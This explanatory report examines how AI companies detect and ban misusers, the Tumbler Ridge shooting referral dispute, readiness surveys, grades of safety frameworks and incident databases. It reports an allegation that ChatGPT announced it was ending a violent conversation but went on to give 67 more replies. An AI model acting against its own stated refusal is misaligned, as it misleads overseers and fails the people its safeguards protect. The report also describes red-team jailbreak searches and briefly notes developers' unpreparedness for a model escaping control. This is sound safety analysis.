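A company can take smaller steps before banning a user. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for companies that build on its models, describes how OpenAI holds back a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, then releases or stops the answer. This delays an innocent user only briefly. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it can block that user from the model. A company could also limit how many requests a suspicious user may send, or move them to a weaker model that can do less harm.

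In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a gentler process for business customers. Microsoft e-mails the customer when it has confirmed abuse and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends or ends their access.

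Warnings work best on people who broke a rule without realising it. Someone determined to misuse the system learns from a warning that they are being watched, and perhaps which requests to reword, so a company would be wise not to warn a user who wants help with a weapon.

### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, so even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million users, and 1,000 of them misuse it. Its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct flags and clear 98% of the wrong ones.

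| Stage | Misusers | Other users | Misusers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flags from the detector | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Bans after review | 855 | about 200 | 81% |

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban more than ten innocent people for every misuser. Reviewing each case first reduces that to about one innocent person for every four misusers. But at ten minutes a case, the reviews take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The reviewers also clear 95 misusers, and the detector misses another 50.

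The detector's mistakes are not random, which limits the benefit of waiting for a second flag. If they were random, only about ten innocent users would get two flags, compared with about 900 misusers. But a crime novelist whose murder scene sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. The repeat-offender rule that Microsoft suggests to its Azure customers would therefore catch the novelist too, unless somebody reads the requests.

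These numbers are also a reason to start with small sanctions. A company can delay 10,000 innocent people by a few seconds without waiting for a reviewer, but it can't reasonably ban them all.

### Knowing who the user is

An account usually begins with an e-mail address, which a blocked user can replace for free. A telephone number or payment card takes more effort to replace. A device's settings and internet address can link a new account to an old one, although a whole school may share an internet address. The strongest link is an identity check, which banks call "know your customer". Clymer and colleagues cite login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, as an example. Such checks shut out people without the right documents, and keeping the records makes an AI company a more attractive target for thieves.

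A developer can't use these methods to identify people who use its model through a deployer's product. For example, if a travel firm uses the developer's model in its chatbot, the developer can't tell which traveller sent which request.

*Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a partial solution in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The deployer attaches a GUID, a string of characters that identifies one user, to each request. Azure combines the results of several detectors into an abuse score for each user. It then reports either everyone above a threshold or a fixed number of users with the highest scores, and the deployer decides what to do about them. A threshold seems better, because a list of the 50 highest scores will contain 50 people even in a month when nobody misuses the product. Deployers have to opt in, which requires sending the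 identifiers, applying a content filter and setting up a database for the results.

Microsoft's own abuse monitoring is separate and applies to the customer's Azure resource (its installation of the service) rather than to individual users. In May 2026 a customer with free credits for start-ups complained on Microsoft's support forum that it had been unable to deploy any model for several days. A moderator replied that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the resource. It is unclear whether the block was justified, but it stopped the customer from deploying even unrelated models.

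OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that deployers send a "safety identifier" for each user. It says these identifiers help it block one person instead of the deployer's whole organisation. They replaced an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to hash each username or e-mail address, which turns it into a string that is hard to convert back. For visitors who haven't logged in, deployers can send a session number.

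Deployers have a good reason to label requests by user when asked. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, groups all of a customer's unlabelled requests under one identity. Its *User tracking* page warns that a developer's block on one person can then affect the customer's whole account.

Identifiers still have weaknesses. A session number changes on the next visit, so blocking it achieves little. A dishonest deployer could invent a new identifier for every request. The same person may have different identifiers in two products, so a block in one would not carry over to the other. Hashing protects privacy only partly. Unless the deployer adds a secret value before hashing, anyone with a list of e-mail addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches.

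### What the ban figures can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). That is almost eight times the number in the previous half-year. The table also includes figures from the page's January 2026 and August 2025 editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that quotes the January edition.

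| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. That was 10.6% of the appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year (1,700 of 52,000) and 4.2% in late 2024 (1,500 of 36,000). The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more forgiving.

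The reversals amount to fewer than four in every 1,000 bans, but that would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. Many probably open another account or switch to a competitor instead, so the number of wrongful bans could be much higher. The company could get a better estimate by having fresh reviewers recheck a random sample of bans. If they found 50 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the company could be fairly confident that its error rate was between about 4% and 6%.

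The totals don't measure misuse either. An eightfold rise could mean more misuse, better detection or a wave of accounts that one group opened automatically. A person who opens 100 accounts and loses them all counts 100 times. The totals also mix very different offences. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons for a ban that include repeated violations of the company's usage policy and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Someone who signed up from the wrong country may have done nothing harmful with the model.

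The most useful figure for a response plan would be the time between the first misuse and the ban, which Anthropic's page doesn't give. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once reviewers have decided that someone deserves a ban, so its aim covers only the time taken to carry out that decision.

### What a ban costs an attacker

A ban slows an attacker down only until they regain access. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that delay separately from the other safeguards. Repeatedly banning the red team that searches for jailbreaks would give its members less time to search and make the results more erratic. The developer therefore keeps their accounts open, tells them each time it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time so that they still have a reason to avoid bans.

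A second red team measures the penalty by timing how long it takes to get past the identity checks. Experts estimate the time for methods that testers cannot legally use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer needs to repeat this test only when it changes its checks, and existing studies may already include these times.

In a hypothetical example, a tester spends 30 hours getting 20 harmful requests answered and would have been banned five times along the way. If opening a new account takes ten minutes and requires only a new e-mail address, the bans add 50 minutes. If the identity check takes two days to defeat, the same five bans add ten days. Only the longer delay would discourage many people. The developer then uses the total in the uplift model described earlier.

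Assuming that each ban delays an attacker by a fixed time may overstate how well bans work. An attacker who buys 20 accounts in advance can switch to the next one in seconds, so they mostly lose money rather than time. Bans also do little against misuse that needs only one answer, because the attacker already has that answer when the account is banned.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, and herself.

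O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for spotting people who return after a ban.

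Returning after the ban may have been easy. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), one of the lawsuits over the shooting alleges that an OpenAI help article told people with deactivated accounts how to register again "immediately" with a different e-mail address or a sub-address (a variation that delivers to the same inbox). If that is right, a determined user could get around the ban in a few minutes. OpenAI had also not linked the user's new conversations to her old ones, so it lost track of someone who had worried its staff.

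A California judge has ordered the release of the shooter's chats (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Excerpts appear in a complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school. They begin in December 2024 with requests for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters (McIntyre, *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT*, 2026). At that stage, her requests would have looked much like the crime novelist's.

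According to the complaint, by May 2025 she was discussing a hypothetical attack on West Edmonton Mall and asking about its security. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but when she persisted, it produced 67 more replies in the same thread. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, locking the conversation after the refusal would have stopped those replies without waiting for a reviewer. She could have started another conversation, but an automatic lock could also have alerted staff that day.

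### When to tell the police

Banning a person from a model can't stop them from carrying out a shooting. Only somebody outside OpenAI could have stopped this one, so most of the argument since has been about OpenAI not calling the police. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, says that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have led to a visit that prevented them or to a file that nobody opened again before February, but it would at least have given the police a chance to act.

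The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Later complaints allege that the company's public relations side, under its global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and lawyers who handle such cases report to him.

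Outsiders can't yet resolve this dispute. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A company could make such disputes easier to resolve by naming in advance who decides on referrals, and by recording the reviewers' advice and any reason for rejecting it.

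Chief executive Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. By then OpenAI had relaxed its test for referrals and no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary says some of these changes came several months before the letter, and that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

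Relaxing the test was sensible, because "imminent" is a poor standard for a threat that may take months to develop. If the shooter had not yet decided by June to carry out the February attack, reviewers could have applied the old rule correctly and still not called the police. But the new rule keeps the word "imminent", so its effect depends largely on how reviewers interpret that word.

A looser test also means that more innocent people are reported to the police. Suppose ten of the hypothetical service's 10 million users are planning an attack, the detector flags all of them and reviewers refer nine. If the reviewers also wrongly refer 1% of the other 10,900 or so people flagged, the police get about 118 reports, of which 109 concern someone with no such plan. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how the police respond. A quiet conversation with the family does little harm and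 might prevent a massacre, but armed officers at the door could badly frighten an innocent person or endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

Reports of child sexual abuse material require less guesswork. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. For 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload to the digital fingerprint of a known image. Murder plans can't be checked against a list of known examples, so a reviewer has to judge what a person intends from what they type.

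The courts may decide whether companies have any duty to warn. Stacey points to a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. The first argument seems strong because the precedent is about therapists, but it doesn't address a broader concern. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the only people checking these safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

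### What blocking costs other users

Someone whose account is banned by mistake may lose access to months of work. Anthropic reduces the damage by letting banned individual users log in to export their data and file an appeal. But it promises only to reply as soon as it can, which may be too late for a person with a deadline.

A block does more damage when colleagues share an account. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes reports of whole organisations losing access to Claude, and questions whether administrators' access, appeals and billing stay coordinated in such cases. An appeals process is of little use if the administrator who would file the appeal can't log in. A company that relies on one supplier should keep a second contact route and a fallback, as it would for a technical failure.

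Careful review protects people from wrongful bans but requires reviewers to read private conversations. OpenAI says it limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. Eligible Azure customers who don't want Microsoft to store their prompts and have people read them can apply for modified monitoring. A hospital has good reason to apply, but if approved, it has to do more to catch misuse by its own staff.

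Researchers who study dangerous subjects can look like misusers. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it analyse an attack. OpenAI has a special-access programme for life scientists who need a less restricted service. Approving such people in advance spares them repeated flags, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to thieves, so those accounts need stronger identity checks than ordinary ones.

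Some banned users will switch to a model they can download, where nobody monitors their use. A ban still hinders someone who needs abilities that only the best commercial models have, but it does much less to stop someone who wants abusive images if a downloaded tool makes them just as well. In such cases, a company may protect people better by restricting the account and monitoring it than by closing it, but only if the restrictions reliably prevent further harm.

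## Surveys, audits and incident databases on readiness

Most organisations that use AI have never had an incident that reached the press, so it is hard to judge from case histories how prepared they are. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs around the world. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said they would need longer.

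The 56% of respondents who didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system may still work somewhere that could do so within an hour. About four in five of those who gave a time said an hour or less. If everyone who gave a time was right, at least 32% of all respondents work somewhere that could halt a system within an hour, and the figure could be as high as 88%.

Some respondents, such as auditors and privacy specialists, do not need to know because they would not normally operate the switch. ISACA's published figures do not separate them from the security staff who might. But if the person who notices the harm doesn't know who can stop the system, finding out adds to the decision time. One respondent in five did not know who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm at their organisation.

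The sample comes from one broad profession, which could distort the results in either direction. Organisations with nobody in that profession are missing, and they are probably less prepared. A bank with 50 respondents counts 50 times, and it may be better prepared than most.

ISACA also released separate figures for Europe, from a February 2026 poll of 681 people. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% said they could do so within half an hour. ISACA took this to suggest that at most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The figures don't support that, because many of the 59% may work for organisations that can halt a system quickly without being aware of it. The 21% also isn't evidence that Europe is slower, because the worldwide figure of 32% is for halting a system within an hour.

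Even a correct answer leaves out detection time, which was by far the largest part of the total for the hypothetical health assistant.

### Plans and tests

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. In the full results, which ISACA published in May, 39% did not know whether a documented process exists. The other 49% have no such process, have one they don't test regularly, or gave no answer.

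Only 12% of respondents had a regularly tested process, which casts doubt on some of the answers from the 32% who said they could halt a system within an hour. Even if all of the 12% were in that group, five in eight of its members based their answer on something weaker, such as experience with other software or a guess. Some of them may still be right, because an engineer who restarts a server every week can know how long it takes without a drill.

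Two surveys by companies that sell related services show a similar pattern. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports one by Keepit, a Danish backup company, on recovering from disruptions that involve AI agents. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports one by Sygnia, an incident response firm, on cyberattacks in general rather than AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Plans and policies | Tests and readiness |
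|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 12% have a documented shutdown process and test it regularly |
| Keepit, in Campus Technology | More than 300 IT decision-makers | 94% are confident that their recovery plans cover AI agents | 32% test those plans monthly |
| Sygnia, in TechTarget | 600 senior IT security decision-makers | 99% have a formal incident response plan | 73% would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came tomorrow |

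The gaps in the table are partly a result of the questions asked. A company that tests its recovery plan every quarter would fail a monthly testing standard, and a careful security chief might never claim to be "fully ready". Keepit's survey is about restoring systems, which a company can do well without being able to stop a harmful agent quickly.

Seniority may explain why Keepit's respondents sound much more confident than ISACA's. IT decision-makers have often approved the recovery plan themselves and may be reluctant to say it wouldn't work. ISACA's respondents include auditors, whose job is to question such plans.

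All three organisations also benefit from bad news about readiness. Keepit sells backups, Sygnia sells incident response, and ISACA's announcements advertise its AI courses and credentials. This gives each of them a reason to choose questions that expose a gap, though it doesn't make the figures false.

Among the surveys, one of banks comes closest to measuring directly whether organizations have kill switches. Nearly three-quarters of banks have none for their AI models, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. Because banks are used to strict supervision, this result is a reason to doubt the optimistic end of the range from 32% to 88%. A bank without a purpose-built switch might still be able to disconnect a model, though perhaps not without stopping other services too.

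An untested kill switch may well work, but nobody can safely rely on it. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker, a little too strongly, that a switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 showed that even a switch with a good record can fail when engineers apply it to something new.

Survey researchers would learn more by asking organisations when they last stopped an AI system, in a drill or an emergency, and how many minutes it took. Respondents could look up the answer, and an answer of "never" would also be informative.

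### Grades for developers' safety frameworks

The surveys mostly cover organisations that use AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, covers companies that build the most capable models. SaferAI scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check them.

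Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there is 20%, but a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 75%. Naming the person who can withdraw a model, for example, doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. SaferAI suggests that governance may be easier to improve than other areas because companies can borrow methods from older industries.

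Few of the frameworks put an executive in charge of risk, and the median score for doing so is zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to check that a kill switch works. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say, so staff would have to settle that during an emergency while the harm continued.

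The companies are even less prepared for a model escaping their control. SaferAI found that they typically describe research they hope to do on this problem instead of measures they could use now.

These grades are based on documents, so a company would get no credit for an excellent kill switch that it never mentions. Z.AI's claim that it can roll back a model within 12 hours, for example, comes from its answers to a questionnaire, so someone grading only frameworks would not find it. SaferAI also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. It accepts that written commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that its scores depend partly on judgement.

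A company's score can also change when its practice doesn't. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a step back from the commitment. Anthropic has since moved its response to safety incidents into a separate compliance document, which could lower its score for the original framework even if its staff respond as before. Google DeepMind has also published a new version of its framework since the assessment, so the scores reflect the situation in late 2025.

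Companies may score low partly because the law discourages them from being more specific. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour risks a fine if it takes two. It could largely avoid that risk by promising only to act "as appropriate".

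### How experts ranked incident playbooks

If most organisations lack tested plans, it matters whether writing them is a good use of money. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda mentioned earlier, ranks possible projects for making AI more secure. The results came from interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and were refined in a workshop. More than 20 contributors ranked the projects separately for importance and cost-effectiveness.

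Developing incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security guidance and a specification for top-tier red-teaming. It did not make the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first and sharing information about incidents between companies and governments ranked second.

The two results are compatible if playbooks take little work. A project with a moderate benefit can be excellent value when a few people can finish it in a few months, while a national deterrence strategy involves much of a government. But the ranking is based on opinions, and nobody measured how much work a playbook takes or how much harm it prevents. There were also so few participants that replacing one or two of them could have changed the order.

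The agenda also focuses mainly on security threats, such as stolen model weights and AI agents that attack the systems they run on. A health assistant that gives dangerous advice without any attacker involved falls outside this main focus. Patient safety experts might have ranked response plans much higher.

Three of the authors have a financial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The agenda discloses this and says that RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict is most worrying for the red-teaming project, which ranked second. The disclosure doesn't link playbooks to Irregular's services, so their ranking is less suspect.

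### What companies reportedly did after incidents

Databases of AI incidents can be used to study responses without relying on anyone's confidence or promises. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to read one news article per entry and list what people had done in response. The model found no response, or no real incident, in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost another nine, leaving 6,893.

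The model then gave each entry up to five labels from a list of 32. Two labels cover the measures in a response plan. "System and feature restrictions" means someone disabled, limited or withdrew part of a system. "Usage and access limitations" means someone restricted where or how people could use it, as when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority.

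Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries had at least one of these two labels, or about 1,340 to 1,740 entries in total. Investigations were more common, at 30.1% to 42.8%, as was action by courts, police or regulators, at 33.5% to 44.6%. Public denials and similar defensive responses appeared in 3.3% to 4.4%. Popchanovska and colleagues think this last figure is too low because few articles are written about companies staying silent.

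The figures of a fifth and a quarter probably understate how often companies switch something off when they can. Some incidents leave little to switch off. When lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, judges fined the lawyers, and none of the five entries about such filings had a restriction label. Journalists are also more likely to hear of a lawsuit than of a feature that an engineer quietly disabled.

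The labels are also broad and sometimes wrong. One entry counts as a restriction although OpenAI only changed how ChatGPT answers personal questions and added reminders to take breaks. Another has a restriction label because an article about ChatGPT's false claims about a Norwegian man also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool. Conversely, neither of the entries on the technology site CNET has a restriction label, even though the site's owner paused AI-written articles after readers found mistakes.

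Popchanovska and colleagues tested the labelling by having two people independently label 300 entries. For each pair of label sets, they calculated

agreement = labels that both chose ÷ labels that either chose

If one person chose "restriction" and "lawsuit" and the other chose only "restriction", the agreement would be 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. Across all 300 entries, the two people shared 931 of 1,417 labels, or 0.66. They chose identical sets for only 81 entries. The model's labels matched each person's more closely (0.76 and 0.81) than the two people's labels matched each other.

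One person labelled 39 of the 300 entries as restrictions of features, the other labelled 56, and the model labelled 50, so the count depends on who applies the label. Both people and the model were working from the names of the labels without their definitions, so they could have agreed on a label while all misreading it in the same way.

### Why the databases can't measure speed or success

Articles often describe a company's plans as completed actions, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not try to separate the two, so a reported restriction may not have happened as described. They also did not check whether a response reduced the harm or stopped it from happening again, which they leave to future work.

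Response times are especially hard to recover when a researcher reads only one article per entry. X first restricted Grok's image editing 11 days after the feature appeared. An article from the first week would have recorded no restriction, and one from the day of the announcement could not have reported that people would find ways around it. Researchers could learn more by following each incident through later coverage, which exists for some cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database with 4,743 related reports, about five per incident.

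*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the data fields in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both had fields for when an incident occurred and who developed and deployed the system, but not for when anyone detected or contained the harm, so nobody could calculate a response time from these fields alone. Adding fields for those two dates would be a small change, but somebody would have to find the dates, which companies rarely publish.

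Seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so its contents partly reflect what they happened to read and considered worth reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* accepts that relying on the media makes the database a poor guide to technical failures, but argues that it is still useful for studying how developers, victims and lawmakers react. Response planners can therefore learn more from it about which responses become public than about which ones work.

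### Comparing the evidence

The surveys suggest that more organizations have a response plan than have a tested ability to carry it out. Sygnia's figures are the clearest evidence, because the same respondents said they had a plan and were not fully ready to use it. ISACA's figures are weaker evidence, since a general AI policy is not a shutdown plan. SaferAI did not test anyone's ability to respond, and the incident databases don't record whether a company had rehearsed its response.

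Sygnia's 99% and SaferAI's median of 18% measure different things. Almost any document with the right title counts as a plan in a survey, while SaferAI marked the contents against 65 criteria. Many of the plans Sygnia's respondents reported would probably also score badly if graded as strictly.

The surveys also suggest that the databases miss most restrictions. *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing*, a survey published by the data security company Kiteworks, found that 22% of organisations that use AI had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one AI deployment in the past year because of worries about data security. If that were true of just 10,000 organisations, 2,200 of them would have made such a change in a single year, which is more than all the restrictions Popchanovska and colleagues counted in three databases. Many of the changes were probably minor or came before any harm,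 so journalists would not have heard of them.

None of these sources tests whether better preparation on paper leads to a faster response. A researcher could compare SaferAI's scores with the companies' response times if the companies published those times. But with only 12 companies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a single unusual incident could create or hide a correlation that strong.
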